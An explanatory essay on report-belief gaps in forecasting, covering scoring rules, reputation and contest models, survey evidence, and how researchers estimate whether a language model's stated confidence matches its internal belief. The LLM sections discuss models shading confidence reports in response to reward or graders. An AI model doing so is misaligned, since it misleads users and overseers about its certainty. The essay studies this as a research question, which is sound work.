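# Why trained reporters might diverge from their internal beliefs

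## What does it mean for a report to differ from a belief?

A weather forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow but announces 90%. The 90% is the forecaster's report, and the 70% is the belief, the probability the forecaster would assign given the information they have. The difference of 20 percentage points is a report-belief gap. The forecaster might announce the higher figure because a bold forecast that comes true can attract more notice than a cautious one. Shading means moving a report away from the belief because doing so is rewarded. It can be upward, as in this example, or downward, as when a forecaster announces 50% to escape blame.

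Meteorologists have written about the problem since the 1960s, and economists have modelled forecasters who compete for reputation or prizes. The same problem arises with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model will state a probability when a user asks for one, and its developers have trained it by rewarding what it writes. It is harder to tell whether the stated probability matches anything inside the model than it is to make the same check for a person. Researchers first have to estimate what the model believes, and a bad estimate can make the report and the belief seem to differ when they don't.

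### Sincere reports can be wrong

Beliefs are subjective. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, Jolliffe and Stephenson object to calling a forecaster's belief the "true probability" of an event, because two forecasters can hold different beliefs about the same event. A forecaster can therefore sincerely report a belief that is very inaccurate.

Forecasters are well calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the events happen, so that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, and it rains on 70 of them. The forecaster is poorly calibrated, but this could have happened in two ways. If they believed 90% each time, there is no gap between report and belief, and the error is in the belief. If they believed 70%, the gap is 20 points. Nobody can tell which happened by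 checking the forecasts against the weather, because the record is the same in both cases.

Reports can also be calibrated without matching the reporter's beliefs. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, even if they privately believe 80% on some mornings and 5% on others. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, cite the similar worry that a language model could achieve calibration by imitating a calibrated person, without reporting any confidence of its own.

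The 30% forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Researchers usually measure calibration and discrimination separately. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across confidence bins. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and gives another 100 at 60% and gets 60 right, the gaps are 20 points and zero, so the ECE is 10 points. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (a rainy day, a correct answer) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on order, a forecaster who turned every 50% into 80% and every 70% into 90% would change their calibration but not their AUROC.

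Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes consistency, the match between a forecaster's judgment and the forecast, from quality, the match between the forecast and what happened. ECE and AUROC both measure quality. A report-belief gap is a failure of consistency, so finding one requires independent evidence of the forecaster's judgment.

### Scores that make honesty pay

One way to get consistent forecasts is to choose a score under which honesty is the best policy. The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Take the forecaster whose belief is 0.7 and who reports some number *p*. By their own lights there is a 0.7 chance of rain, which would cost them (1 − *p*)², and a 0.3 chance of a dry day, which would cost them *p*². Their expected loss is

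0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*² = (*p* − 0.7)² + 0.21.

If a forecaster believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected Brier penalty of 0.21, which comes from uncertainty about the weather that no report can remove. Reporting 0.9 raises the expected penalty to 0.25. A proper scoring rule is a reward whose expected value is highest when the report equals the belief. The Brier score is proper, and so is the logarithmic score, whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

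Absolute error, which seems just as reasonable, rewards the forecaster for reporting more confidence than they have. If they believe the probability of rain is 0.7, their expected loss from reporting *p* is 0.7(1 − *p*) + 0.3*p*, or 0.7 − 0.4*p*. This is lowest when *p* is 1, so they do best by announcing that rain is certain. Jolliffe and Stephenson show that the best report is 1 for every belief above one half and 0 for every belief below it.

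| Report, when the belief is 0.7 | Expected Brier loss | Expected absolute error | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Some forecasting contests use improper scoring rules. The WxChallenge gives players one penalty point for each degree Fahrenheit of error in temperature and half a point for each knot of error in wind. *A Probabilistic WxChallenge Proposal* (2025) criticises these rules because players can game them. It describes a strategy that is, anecdotally, common, which is to submit the average of several computer forecasts even when those forecasts fall into two clusters. For example, a player might think that tomorrow's temperature will be either 30 or 50 degrees, with equal chances. Any forecast from 30 to 50 has an expected penalty of 10 points, but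 a forecast of 40 guarantees exactly 10, so a cautious player will submit a temperature that they do not expect to occur.

Meteorologists call this hedging. For Jolliffe and Stephenson, a forecaster hedges whenever the forecast differs from the belief, in either direction, so announcing 90% on a belief of 70% is hedging even though it sounds bolder. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, trace this usage to the 1960s and note that a flat forecast of "rain" is, strictly speaking, a hedge unless the forecaster is certain. They also note that some later authors depart from this belief-based sense and use the word to mean that relabelling past forecasts would have improved the average score.

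A proper score removes the motive to hedge only if the forecaster cares about nothing but the score. The Brier penalty is mild near the honest report. Shading a report 20 percentage points away from the forecaster's belief adds 0.04 to the expected penalty, and shading it by 5 points adds 0.0025, so a small outside benefit can outweigh the penalty. Murphy and Winkler (1974) reported in *Probability Forecasts* that impressions of how the public reads rain forecasts affected about half of the US National Weather Service forecasters who answered a 1972 survey. Some moved their forecasts toward a plain yes or no and others toward the long-run average, so any claim of shading has to state its direction.

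### Where to look for a language model's belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes for non-specialists the two phases in which developers train a language model. In pre-training, the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the actual next token. In fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. A second model, trained to predict the ratings, usually does part of the rating. This second phase is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its effect on honesty depends on which answers the raters prefer.

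Pre-training in effect applies the logarithmic score to each token, and there is a good argument that this produces calibrated answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, consider a model that puts 70% of its probability on one answer but is right on only 60% of such questions. The model could lower its training loss by giving those answers less probability, and they assume that training makes such easy improvements. They prove parts of this argument, and it fits their experiments on models of many sizes, in which those that had only been pre-trained were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

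But the argument concerns the probability of giving an answer, not a written "90%". In pre-training, those characters are more text to predict, and the best prediction is whatever the human writer would have typed. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) makes the broader point that neither next-token training nor training on preferences requires the probability of an answer to match how often the answer is right. So a model's verbal confidence, the number it writes when a user asks how sure it is, needs to be compared with something else.

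One candidate for a model's degree of belief is the token probability. A researcher can give the model the sentence "Fincher directed Fight Club", ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "True" from the output layer. But this probability is attached to a piece of text rather than to a claim about the world. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so Nakkiran and colleagues sample many full answers, group them by meaning and take the share of the largest group. This share depends on the user's settings, especially temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads its probability over tokens. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training and sampling from the full distribution. Even then, they argue, nobody has explained why the spread of answers should track a degree of belief.

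A second candidate is the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an output. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier, to predict from these activations whether, for example, a statement is true. Herrmann and Levinstein favour this approach over offering the model bets, since a model cannot collect winnings, but they set demanding conditions. Among other things, the probe's reading should be accurate, it should stay coherent when a sentence is rephrased or negated, and the model should use what the probe reads in producing its output. Some early probes failed on negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

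Choices are the third place to look, and the evidence there has improved. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model sixteen questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, including screening patients for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision under different but equivalent terms: acting if the chance exceeds one third, accepting a bet at two to one, or treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. They then tested whether a single hidden number per case, the inferred belief, could predict all the answers. For the most capable models, it predicted them well, and one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of answers.

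That result does not rule out shading. Smolin and Wilder used the model's own stated probabilities to set the scale of the hidden number, so a model that inflated every report would not look inflated on that scale. It would instead appear to switch decisions at the wrong point, for example at a stated 50% when the instructions said 33%. The strongest of the three models they plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the instructed thresholds, which is some evidence against large general inflation in those tasks.

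A report made after reasoning may also differ from a token probability taken before it only because the model changed its mind. When Smolin and Wilder let two models reason first and then asked for a probability several times, about half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences in the reasoning the model had written. Whether models have beliefs at all is an older question. Keeling and Street judged in 2024 that the evidence was inconclusive, and predicting a model's choices well does not refute someone who thinks belief requires a particular kind of mental state. A weaker notion is enough for measuring a gap between report and belief. In this sense, a model's belief is an estimate, drawn from its activations or its choices, of the probability its information supports.

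### Four sources of a gap

Suppose a model reports a probability of 90%, but the best estimate of its belief is 70%. The difference could come from shading, a trained-in bias, a readout failure or a probe advantage. Only shading requires the model to respond to an incentive when it reports.

A model that shades its report is like the forecaster at the start. Something about the expected reward, such as who will read the number or how a grader will score it, changes what the model writes. The model need not have anything like a conscious plan. A researcher can test for shading by changing the incentive and leaving the evidence alone. If the model is shading, its report should change while its belief stays the same.

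A trained-in bias is a habit of reporting too high or too low, which training rewarded and the model follows without calculation. Similarly, a forecaster whose first employer praised confident calls might still say 90% years after leaving. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, cite earlier findings that fine-tuning and RLHF push verbal confidence toward the top of the scale. But *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier researchers tested fine-tuned models only in the chat format, so the format itself might be the cause. Nakkiran and colleagues also find that fine-tuning by reinforcement learning worsens the calibration of the sampled answers. If training has changed the model's belief along with its report, the model is overconfident but sincere, and the two don't differ.

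In a readout failure, the model has information internally that does not reach the words it writes. Miao and Ungar trained a probe on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model whose readings correlated at 0.80 with how often the model answered questions correctly over repeated attempts. The direction in the activations that tracked verbal confidence was almost perpendicular to the direction that tracked accuracy. The model was only pre-trained, so a reward on its answers cannot explain the mismatch. How much information goes unreported seems to vary between models and tasks. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that in a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, activations just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 of a confidence measure based on token probabilities.

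Probe advantage is a fault in comparing a probe with the model's answers, because the probe learns from labelled answers that the model does not have when it responds. The probe may also pick out a pattern that the model never uses. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted errors in the early steps of arithmetic problems and trained probes to detect them. The probes detected the errors with an AUROC above 0.98, but their readings were close to useless for predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong. Goel and colleagues call this knowing without saying, but the result is equally consistent with a trace of the error that is present in the activations and that the model does not use. Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use can be tested by altering the activations along the direction the probe found and checking whether the model's answers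 change. If they do not, the probe has given no reason to think that the model believes something other than the 90% it stated.

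## Why would a forecaster misreport to build a reputation or win a contest?

Forecasters can shade their reports to build a reputation for being well informed or to win a prize for beating other forecasters. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) modelled both incentives using the same statistical set-up and found that they push forecasts in opposite directions. The forecasters in these models do not care what anyone does with the forecast, so neither model covers a stock analyst who praises a share because their bank wants to sell it.

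### The honest forecast

Suppose that a forecaster has to predict next year's economic growth. From published information, everyone expects about 2%. The forecaster also has private evidence, a signal, which points to 4%. In the model, growth follows a normal distribution with mean *m* and precision *v*, where precision is one divided by the variance. The signal *s* equals true growth plus a random error with precision *t*. The forecaster's best estimate is a weighted average of the two:

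honest forecast = [*t*/(*t* + *v*)] *s* + [*v*/(*t* + *v*)] *m*.

Let *m* = 2, *s* = 4 and *t* = *v* = 1. The public information and the signal are equally precise, so the honest forecast is halfway between them, at 3.0%. The report here is a single number rather than a probability, so the belief we compare it with is this expected value.

Honest forecasts vary less than growth, because each forecaster discounts a noisy signal. In the example, the variance of honest forecasts is half that of growth. Honest forecasters working alone would therefore produce cautious forecasts, which journalists sometimes treat as evidence that forecasters are copying each other.

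### How reputation pulls forecasts toward the public view

In the reputation model, clients pay more to forecasters who seem to have precise signals. Neither the clients nor the forecaster knows at the start how precise the signals are. The clients hear the forecast, later see the actual growth, and infer how close the forecaster's signal was to it.

Clients who expect honesty can work backward from a forecast of 3.0%. They know that the forecaster averaged a signal with the public 2%, so they infer that the signal was 4%. But the forecaster expects growth of 3%, so he expects the signal to look wrong by one point. He would make a better impression if clients thought the signal had been 3%. An honest forecaster with a signal of 3% would announce 2.5%, so he announces 2.5%. This lowers the expected squared distance between the signal that clients infer and actual growth from 1.5 to 0.5.

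The forecaster has applied the honest formula twice, first to the true signal to find the belief, then to that belief as if it were the signal. The weight on the true signal is therefore [*t*/(*t* + *v*)]², or one quarter in the example. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) explains that forecasters look better informed if clients think their predictions rest entirely on private evidence. The incentive to misreport disappears if there is no public information, or if the signal is perfect and the forecaster doesn't need public information.

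### What happens when clients expect shading

A forecast of 2.5% misleads clients only if they expect honest forecasts. If they learn that forecasters put a weight of one quarter on their signals, they will read 2.5% as a signal of 4%. The forecaster, who still wants to appear to have a signal of 3%, will then announce 2.25%. Once clients adjust to that, the best report is 2.125%. The same thing happens under any rule that lets clients recover the exact signal, so the process ends only when every forecaster announces 2% and clients learn nothing.

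Economists look for an equilibrium, a situation in which the clients' expectations are correct and the forecaster cannot gain by acting differently. Always announcing 2% is one equilibrium. Ottaviani and Sørensen also found a more informative one with only two messages. The forecaster sends the high message if the signal is above 2% and the low message if it is below. The wording does not matter, and "better than expected" and "worse than expected" would do. Translated into the growth rate that clients should expect after hearing them, the messages are

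*m* ± √(2*t*/[π*v*(*v* + *t*)]),

which is about 2.56% or 1.44% in the example.

This arrangement is stable because every high signal leads to the same message, so the forecaster cannot pretend that a signal of 4% was 3%. The forecaster can lie only by sending the low message, and a forecaster who thinks growth will probably exceed 2% would expect that to look worse to clients.

The forecaster with a signal of 4% now believes 3.0% but reports 2.56%. A forecaster with a signal of 2.2% believes 2.1% and also reports 2.56%. These gaps cancel out on average, so the reports are coarse but not biased toward the public view. Clients still lose information. The mean squared error of the forecasts rises from 0.50 under honest reporting to 0.68, compared with 1 if everyone always announces 2%. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) describes a similar result in a companion model by the same economists,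 where even the most informative equilibrium has at most two messages, so an expert can convey the direction of their evidence but not its strength.

### Fixed scores and forecasters who know their own ability

Clients could restore honesty by committing in advance to judge forecasters only by the distance between forecast and outcome. The forecaster would then do best to announce 3.0%, the growth they expect. This is the same remedy as a proper scoring rule. But the commitment is hard to keep, because once the outcome is known, clients can learn more about a forecaster's talent by working out the signal than by looking at the error alone. A forecaster who expects clients to do this will return to shading.

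The pull toward the public view also depends on forecasters knowing no more about their own talent than clients do. Ottaviani and Sørensen question whether this would last, since forecasters learn about the quality of their own work sooner. If one forecaster's signals have a precision of 1 and another's have a precision of 3, the first forecaster's honest forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.71 points around the public view and the second's have 0.87 points, because better evidence deserves more weight. Bold forecasts are therefore a sign of talent. A weaker forecaster who knows they are weaker can imitate the stronger one by putting a weight of three quarters on a signal of 4% and announcing 3.5%. The desire for a good reputation then leads to exaggeration, in which the report gives private evidence more weight than the honest forecast would.

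Economists disagree about how this behavior should change over a career. Valsecchi describes a model by Prendergast and Stole in which managers know their ability and invest in the same project year after year. At first they overreact to new evidence to look talented, but later they resist it because changing course would suggest that their earlier decisions were wrong. Ottaviani and Sørensen mention the opposite possibility, that young forecasters, who don't yet know their ability, stay near the public view, while older ones, who do, exaggerate.

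A third account makes caution grow with status. In Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, an expert recommends either a safe option or a risky one. The safe option leaves the expert's reputation unchanged, because nobody finds out whether the risky one would have worked. The expert recommends the risky option only if its chance of success is above

loss from failure / (gain from success + loss from failure).

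The threshold is 50% for an unknown expert who would gain as much from a success as they would lose from a failure, and 75% for a famous expert who would lose three times as much as they would gain. An employer could lower the famous expert's threshold to 50% with a bonus for success worth twice the reputational gain. The prediction that famous experts are more cautious depends on the assumption that the loss from failure grows relative to the gain from success as reputation rises.

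### Following rivals and agreeing with the boss

A rival's earlier decision can pull a forecaster toward it, just as published information can. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models two managers who decide one after the other whether to invest. Neither knows whether they are talented. A talented manager receives an informative signal, while an untalented manager's signal is noise. If both are talented, they receive the same signal.

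Suppose the first manager invests, but the second manager's evidence is unfavourable. If the second manager invests anyway and both lose money, their employers may conclude that two talented people saw the same misleading evidence. If the second manager refuses, the employers know that the two cannot both be talented. The second manager may therefore do better by imitating the first and sharing the blame for a failure than by acting on their own evidence.

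In a comment on that paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that, except in degenerate cases, herding can occur even if talented managers don't see the same evidence. The first manager's decision to invest becomes public information, like the 2% in the growth example, and makes success seem more likely to everyone. If the second manager then gets an unfavourable signal, it looks more likely to be a mistake, so a manager who wants to seem well informed has a reason to hide it.

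Employees may also report what their superiors already think. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) studies firms that evaluate workers subjectively. In the model, as described in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men*, a boss wants to know some quantity and has a rough estimate of it. A worker can produce a better estimate by working harder. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can check the worker's effort only by comparing the two estimates, and so pays more when they are close.

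A worker who is paid for agreeing with the boss, but knows nothing about the boss's estimate, has no reason to lie, because their best guess at the boss's number is their best guess at the truth. If the worker hears a rumour about what the boss thinks, honesty would require treating it as weak evidence about the quantity and adjusting slightly, but a worker paid for agreement adjusts further. The extra adjustment is toward the boss's supposed view, so if that view is extreme, the worker may give an estimate more extreme than their belief. Prendergast finds that a firm may avoid incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest, even though it loses some of their effort.

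### A laboratory test of the reputation model

These models are hard to test with real forecasts because researchers cannot see a forecaster's private evidence. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, avoided the problem by supplying the evidence themselves. They recruited 94 people and assigned each to be a reporter or an evaluator for 64 rounds, with new pairs in every round. In each round, a ball came from one of two equally likely urns. Every ball had a coloured shell, which the reporter saw, and a core, whose colour the reporter had to predict. In the informative urn, the shell and core always matched. In the uninformative urn, half the shells were blue and half orange, whatever the core's colour.

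The evaluator saw the report and then the core, and estimated the probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. The reporter's pay rose with that estimate, so reporters wanted to seem well informed. They had to say "blue" if the shell was blue, but could say either colour if it was orange. Before seeing the shell, they chose whether to tell the truth or always say "blue".

The researchers varied how predictable the core was. In half of the rounds, 8 of the 10 balls in each urn had blue cores. A reporter who saw an orange shell should still have put the probability of a blue core at 57%, because the shell might have been uninformative. If the evaluator trusted every report, a truthful report would get an average rating of 29% and a lie 38%. In the other rounds, only 6 of the 10 cores were blue, so the probability of a blue core after an orange shell was 33%. With a trusting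 evaluator, a truthful report would then get 44% and a lie 22%. Even in these rounds, honesty was the better choice only if the evaluator put the probability that the reporter was truthful at 4/7 or higher.

Once the participants had some experience, reporters told the truth 49% of the time with 6 blue cores and 37% of the time with 8. The difference was statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but not large. About 41% of reporters lied most of the time in both conditions, and 30% usually told the truth in both, even when lying paid better. Only 15% switched between honesty and lying as the theory predicts. Meloso and colleagues suggest that many of the consistently honest reporters disliked lying, a motive the model leaves out.

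The evaluators behaved less as expected. Since reporters lied more often with 8 blue cores than with 6, a wrong report of "blue" should have been weaker evidence about the urn. Given how often reporters lied, the correct rating after such a report was 40% with 6 blue cores and 44% with 8. The evaluators' average ratings were 35% and 30%, so they penalized the error more with 8 blue cores, when they should have penalized it less. Their ratings implied that they thought reporters were more honest with 8 blue cores, although reporters were actually less honest. The researchers could reproduce this pattern by assuming that evaluators mistook accurate reports for honest ones and inaccurate reports for lies.

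In two further experiments, the researchers replaced the evaluators with computers. When the computer always treated reports as truthful, reporters told the truth about 66% of the time with 6 blue cores, up from 49% with human evaluators. With 8 blue cores, the rate did not change significantly. When the computer instead started with no firm assumption and learned from experience, reporters behaved much as they did with human evaluators. This supports the prediction that honesty depends on trust as well as on uncertainty about the outcome. The study did not test what happens when forecasters compete with each other.

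### Why contests reward exaggeration

Ottaviani and Sørensen's second model replaces the clients' judgment with a contest in which the closest forecast wins. The *Wall Street Journal*, for example, has rewarded the most accurate forecaster in its survey with an article. To simplify the mathematics, the model has an unlimited number of forecasters. A forecaster wins only by naming the exact outcome, and divides the prize with everyone else who named it. The expected prize from a forecast is therefore proportional to

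probability of being right / number of rivals who would also be right.

Suppose the forecaster who believes growth will be 3.0% has only honest rivals. Their forecasts stay close to 2%, because they all give weight to the public information. If growth turns out to be 4%, few of them will have predicted it. Moving from 3% to 4% reduces the forecaster's chance of being right to 37% of its previous value, but reduces the number of people sharing the prize to 22% of its previous value, so the expected prize rises by 65%. The best forecast against honest rivals is exactly 4.0%, which puts all the weight on the private signal.

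If rivals report honestly, a forecaster gains by exaggerating at least a little, however precise the public information and the forecaster's own signal are. The honest forecast is the most likely to be right, but moving slightly further from the public view barely lowers that probability and leaves fewer rivals making the same forecast. If the public information is more than about 1.6 times as precise as the signal, the gain from having fewer rivals is so large that a more extreme forecast is always better.

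Rivals have the same incentive, of course, and as they spread out there is less to gain from moving away from them. If all the rivals put a weight of *A* on their signals, the best weight in reply is

*t* / [*t* + *v* − *t*(1 − *A*)²/*A*²],

provided the denominator is positive. In equilibrium everyone uses the same weight, *C*, so *C* must be the best reply to itself. This condition simplifies to *vC*² = *t*(1 − *C*), and its positive solution is

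*C* = [√(*t*² + 4*vt*) − *t*] / (2*v*).

In the example, *C* is 0.618, so the forecaster announces 3.24%. This is less extreme than the 4.0% that would be best against honest rivals, but still above the forecaster's belief of 3.0%.

Forecasters in a contest still exaggerate when everyone expects it, because the prize depends on the forecast itself and not on what clients infer from it. Clients who know the formula can work back from a forecast of 3.24% to the forecaster's signal of 4% and belief of 3.0%, so the forecast misleads only those who take it literally.

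| Situation | Weight on signal | Forecast if the signal is 4% | Mean squared error | Correlation of forecast with its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast | 0.50 | 3.00% | 0.50 | zero |
| Reputation, clients expect honesty | 0.25 | 2.50% | 0.63 | negative |
| Reputation, two-message equilibrium | not fixed | 2.56% | 0.68 | zero |
| Contest equilibrium | 0.62 | 3.24% | 0.53 | positive |

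Researchers can use the last column, where the error is the forecast minus the outcome, to look for shading without seeing anyone's signal. If forecasters exaggerate, their above-average forecasts will tend to be too high and their below-average forecasts too low, with the reverse pattern if they shade toward the public view. But a correlation of zero does not prove honesty, because the coarse reports in the two-message equilibrium also produce it.

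### Disagreement without different beliefs

Forecasters can disagree in public even when none of them has private evidence. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, by Laster, Bennett and Geoum, models forecasters who all have the same information and know what the others are predicting. Employers reduce a forecaster's pay for squared error and add a bonus for the publicity from being right. Those who are right share the publicity equally.

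Suppose 100 forecasters agree that growth has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 25% chance of being 1% and a 25% chance of being 3%. If employers care only about accuracy, all 100 announce 2%. If employers care only about publicity, 50 announce 2%, 25 announce 1% and 25 announce 3%. Each then has the same expected share of the publicity, so nobody gains by switching. The share of forecasters announcing each figure matches its probability, and a reader might mistake the spread for a real difference of opinion.

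If employers value both, the result is in between. For example, if a one-point departure from 2% costs a forecaster 0.75% of the full publicity bonus, about two thirds of forecasters announce 2% and about a sixth announce each of the other two values. Because the possible outcomes are symmetric here, the average forecast is still unbiased, although many individual forecasts are not. Laster and colleagues also predict that forecasters with the most to gain from publicity will make the most unusual forecasts, and they tested this by comparing forecasters across industries.

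### Contests between probability forecasts

Beating a rival is one outside benefit that can outweigh the incentive to report honestly under a proper score. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) showed in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* that a forecaster who receives a proper score but also cares about relative performance should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than their belief.

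Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain, and thinks a rival is equally likely to announce anything from 50% to 90%, whether or not it will rain. The higher forecast wins if it rains, and the lower one wins if it doesn't. Since rain is more likely than not, the forecaster can improve the odds of winning by going higher. Announcing 70% gives a 50% chance of winning, while announcing 80% gives a 60% chance and adds 0.01 to the expected Brier penalty. If winning is worth 0.2 on the Brier scale, the extra chance of winning is worth 0.02, and 80% is the best report.

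This pressure does not always move a forecaster away from the crowd. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60% after taking everything into account, including a rival's announcement of 80%. A report above 80% wins if it rains, which the forecaster thinks is 60% likely, while a report below 80% wins only if it stays dry. A forecaster who cares only about winning should therefore report 81% or more, even though their own evidence made them less confident of rain than the rival.

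### When both motives operate

Most forecasters probably care about both their reputation and their rank. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two by multiplying the reputation payoff, raised to the power *d*, by the contest payoff, raised to the power 1 − *d*, so reputation matters more as *d* increases. In the growth example, forecasters are honest only if *d* is exactly 0.2. They exaggerate if it is lower and shade their forecasts toward the public view if it is higher. If *d* is one third, for instance, the forecaster with a signal of 4% announces about 2.73%. The value of 0.2 depends on how the economists chose to measure the two payoffs, but at other levels of precision honesty also requires one exact value of *d*.

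Forecasters now keep shading their reports toward the public view even though clients expect it, because a forecaster who moves too close to 2% gives up too much of the expected prize. But as *d* approaches 0.5, the weight on the signal falls to zero. Beyond that point, clients can no longer recover the exact signal from the report, and forecasts become coarse again.

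## Do human forecasters shade their reports in practice?

Some forecasters probably do, but it is hard to prove. Researchers usually know what a forecaster predicted and what happened, but not what the forecaster believed, so they can't directly measure the gap between report and belief. They look for errors that an honest forecaster would not make, or compare people who have a strong incentive to shade with people who don't. With either method, forecasters who appear to be shading may believe what they announce and be wrong.

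### Looking for exaggeration in forecast errors

In the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters, about 40 forecasters each quarter predict growth, inflation, interest rates and other quantities up to a year ahead. Two findings about this survey seem to conflict. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that the average, or consensus, forecast changes too little when news arrives. Bordalo and co-authors found that individual forecasters change their predictions too much. After a forecaster raises a prediction, the outcome tends to be lower than the new figure.

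Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, show that both facts could arise if forecasters want to stand out, as they do in a contest. In their model, a forecaster is penalized for squared error and rewarded for squared distance from the average forecast. Suppose a forecaster has a private signal, a public signal and a prior expectation, all equally precise. An honest forecast would give each a weight of one third. If the reward for distance is half as large as the penalty for error, the forecaster gives the private signal a weight of one half and the other two one quarter each.

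The forecaster now gives new evidence a total weight of 75%, up from 67%, and so overreacts to news as a whole. But the forecaster gives the public signal too little weight, because it moves everyone's forecast toward the same number. The consensus still adjusts slowly, since a quarter of the weight stays on what everyone expected before.

To test this, Gemmi and Valchev needed a piece of public information. They chose the previous quarter's consensus, which forecasters first see when they prepare their next forecast. They then estimated the equation

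error = *a* + *b*₁ × revision + *b*₂ × surprise + noise.

The error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a forecast that is too high has a negative error. The revision is the change from the forecaster's previous prediction for the same date. The surprise is the previous consensus minus the forecaster's own previous prediction. Forecasters know both the revision and the surprise when they submit a new forecast, so if they are honest and use their information well, neither should predict the error. A negative *b*₁ means they give private evidence too much weight, and a positive *b*₂ means they give public evidence too little weight relative to private evidence.

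For real GDP growth three quarters ahead, *b*₁ was −0.34 and *b*₂ was 0.57. Suppose a forecaster predicted 2% growth last quarter, learned that the consensus was 3%, and now predicts 2.5%. The revision is 0.5 points and the surprise is 1 point. Ignoring the constant, the expected error is (−0.34 × 0.5) + (0.57 × 1), or 0.40 points. Growth should average about 2.9%, so the forecaster would have done better to move most of the way to the consensus.

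The first coefficient was negative for 13 of the 15 quantities, and statistically significant for 12 of those. The second was positive and statistically significant for all 15, ranging from 0.44 for unemployment to 0.93 for state and local government spending. *Biased surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2026), the journal version of the study, keeps the main conclusion and adds further tests that support it.

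Random noise in the forecasts could produce the same pattern. Suppose everyone correctly expects 2% growth, but one forecaster submits 3% by mistake. The revision is +1 and the error is −1, which implies *b*₁ is −1. Next quarter the forecaster returns to 2%. The revision and the surprise are now both −1 and the error is zero, which implies *b*₂ is +1. Juodis and Kučinskas had raised a similar objection to the finding that individuals overreact. Gemmi and Valchev repeated their analysis with a stricter rule for removing extreme forecasts, and the results hardly changed. Large typing errors are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the stricter rule would not remove smaller random errors.

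### The Federal Reserve's internal forecasts

Economists at the Federal Reserve Board forecast many of the same quantities before each meeting on interest rates. These forecasts are for internal use, and the public sees them only after about five years, so the staff have little reason to stand out from private-sector forecasters. If the desire to stand out causes the pattern in the survey, the Fed's forecasts should not show it.

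They mostly do. Gemmi and Valchev ran the same test on 11 quantities. For real GDP, the coefficients were 0.24 and 0.22, and neither differed significantly from zero. The two kinds of government spending were exceptions and showed the same pattern as the private forecasts. Consumer prices were also an exception, although Gemmi and Valchev mention only government spending in their discussion. The coefficient on the surprise for consumer prices was 1.11, which was statistically significant and larger than the 0.68 for private forecasters.

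The comparison is also imprecise, because the Fed supplies one forecast per quarter while the private forecasters supply 40. The 95% confidence interval for the Fed's real GDP surprise coefficient runs from about −0.13 to 0.57, and its upper end just reaches the private forecasters' value. The evidence is clearer for industrial production, where the Fed's interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.28 and the private forecasters' coefficient was 0.79.

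Fed economists and private forecasters differ in more than their incentives. Fed economists produce a forecast together, and pooling their judgments could cancel out one person's random errors or excessive faith in a favourite model. The Fed's results are therefore consistent with private forecasters shading their reports, but also with individuals making sincere mistakes that teams correct.

### Why exaggerate in an anonymous survey?

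Participants in the Philadelphia survey may still shade their forecasts to stand out, even though the survey does not reveal who made which forecast and so cannot bring them public recognition. Most of them also sell or publish forecasts under their own names, and they may give the survey the number they have already prepared for clients.

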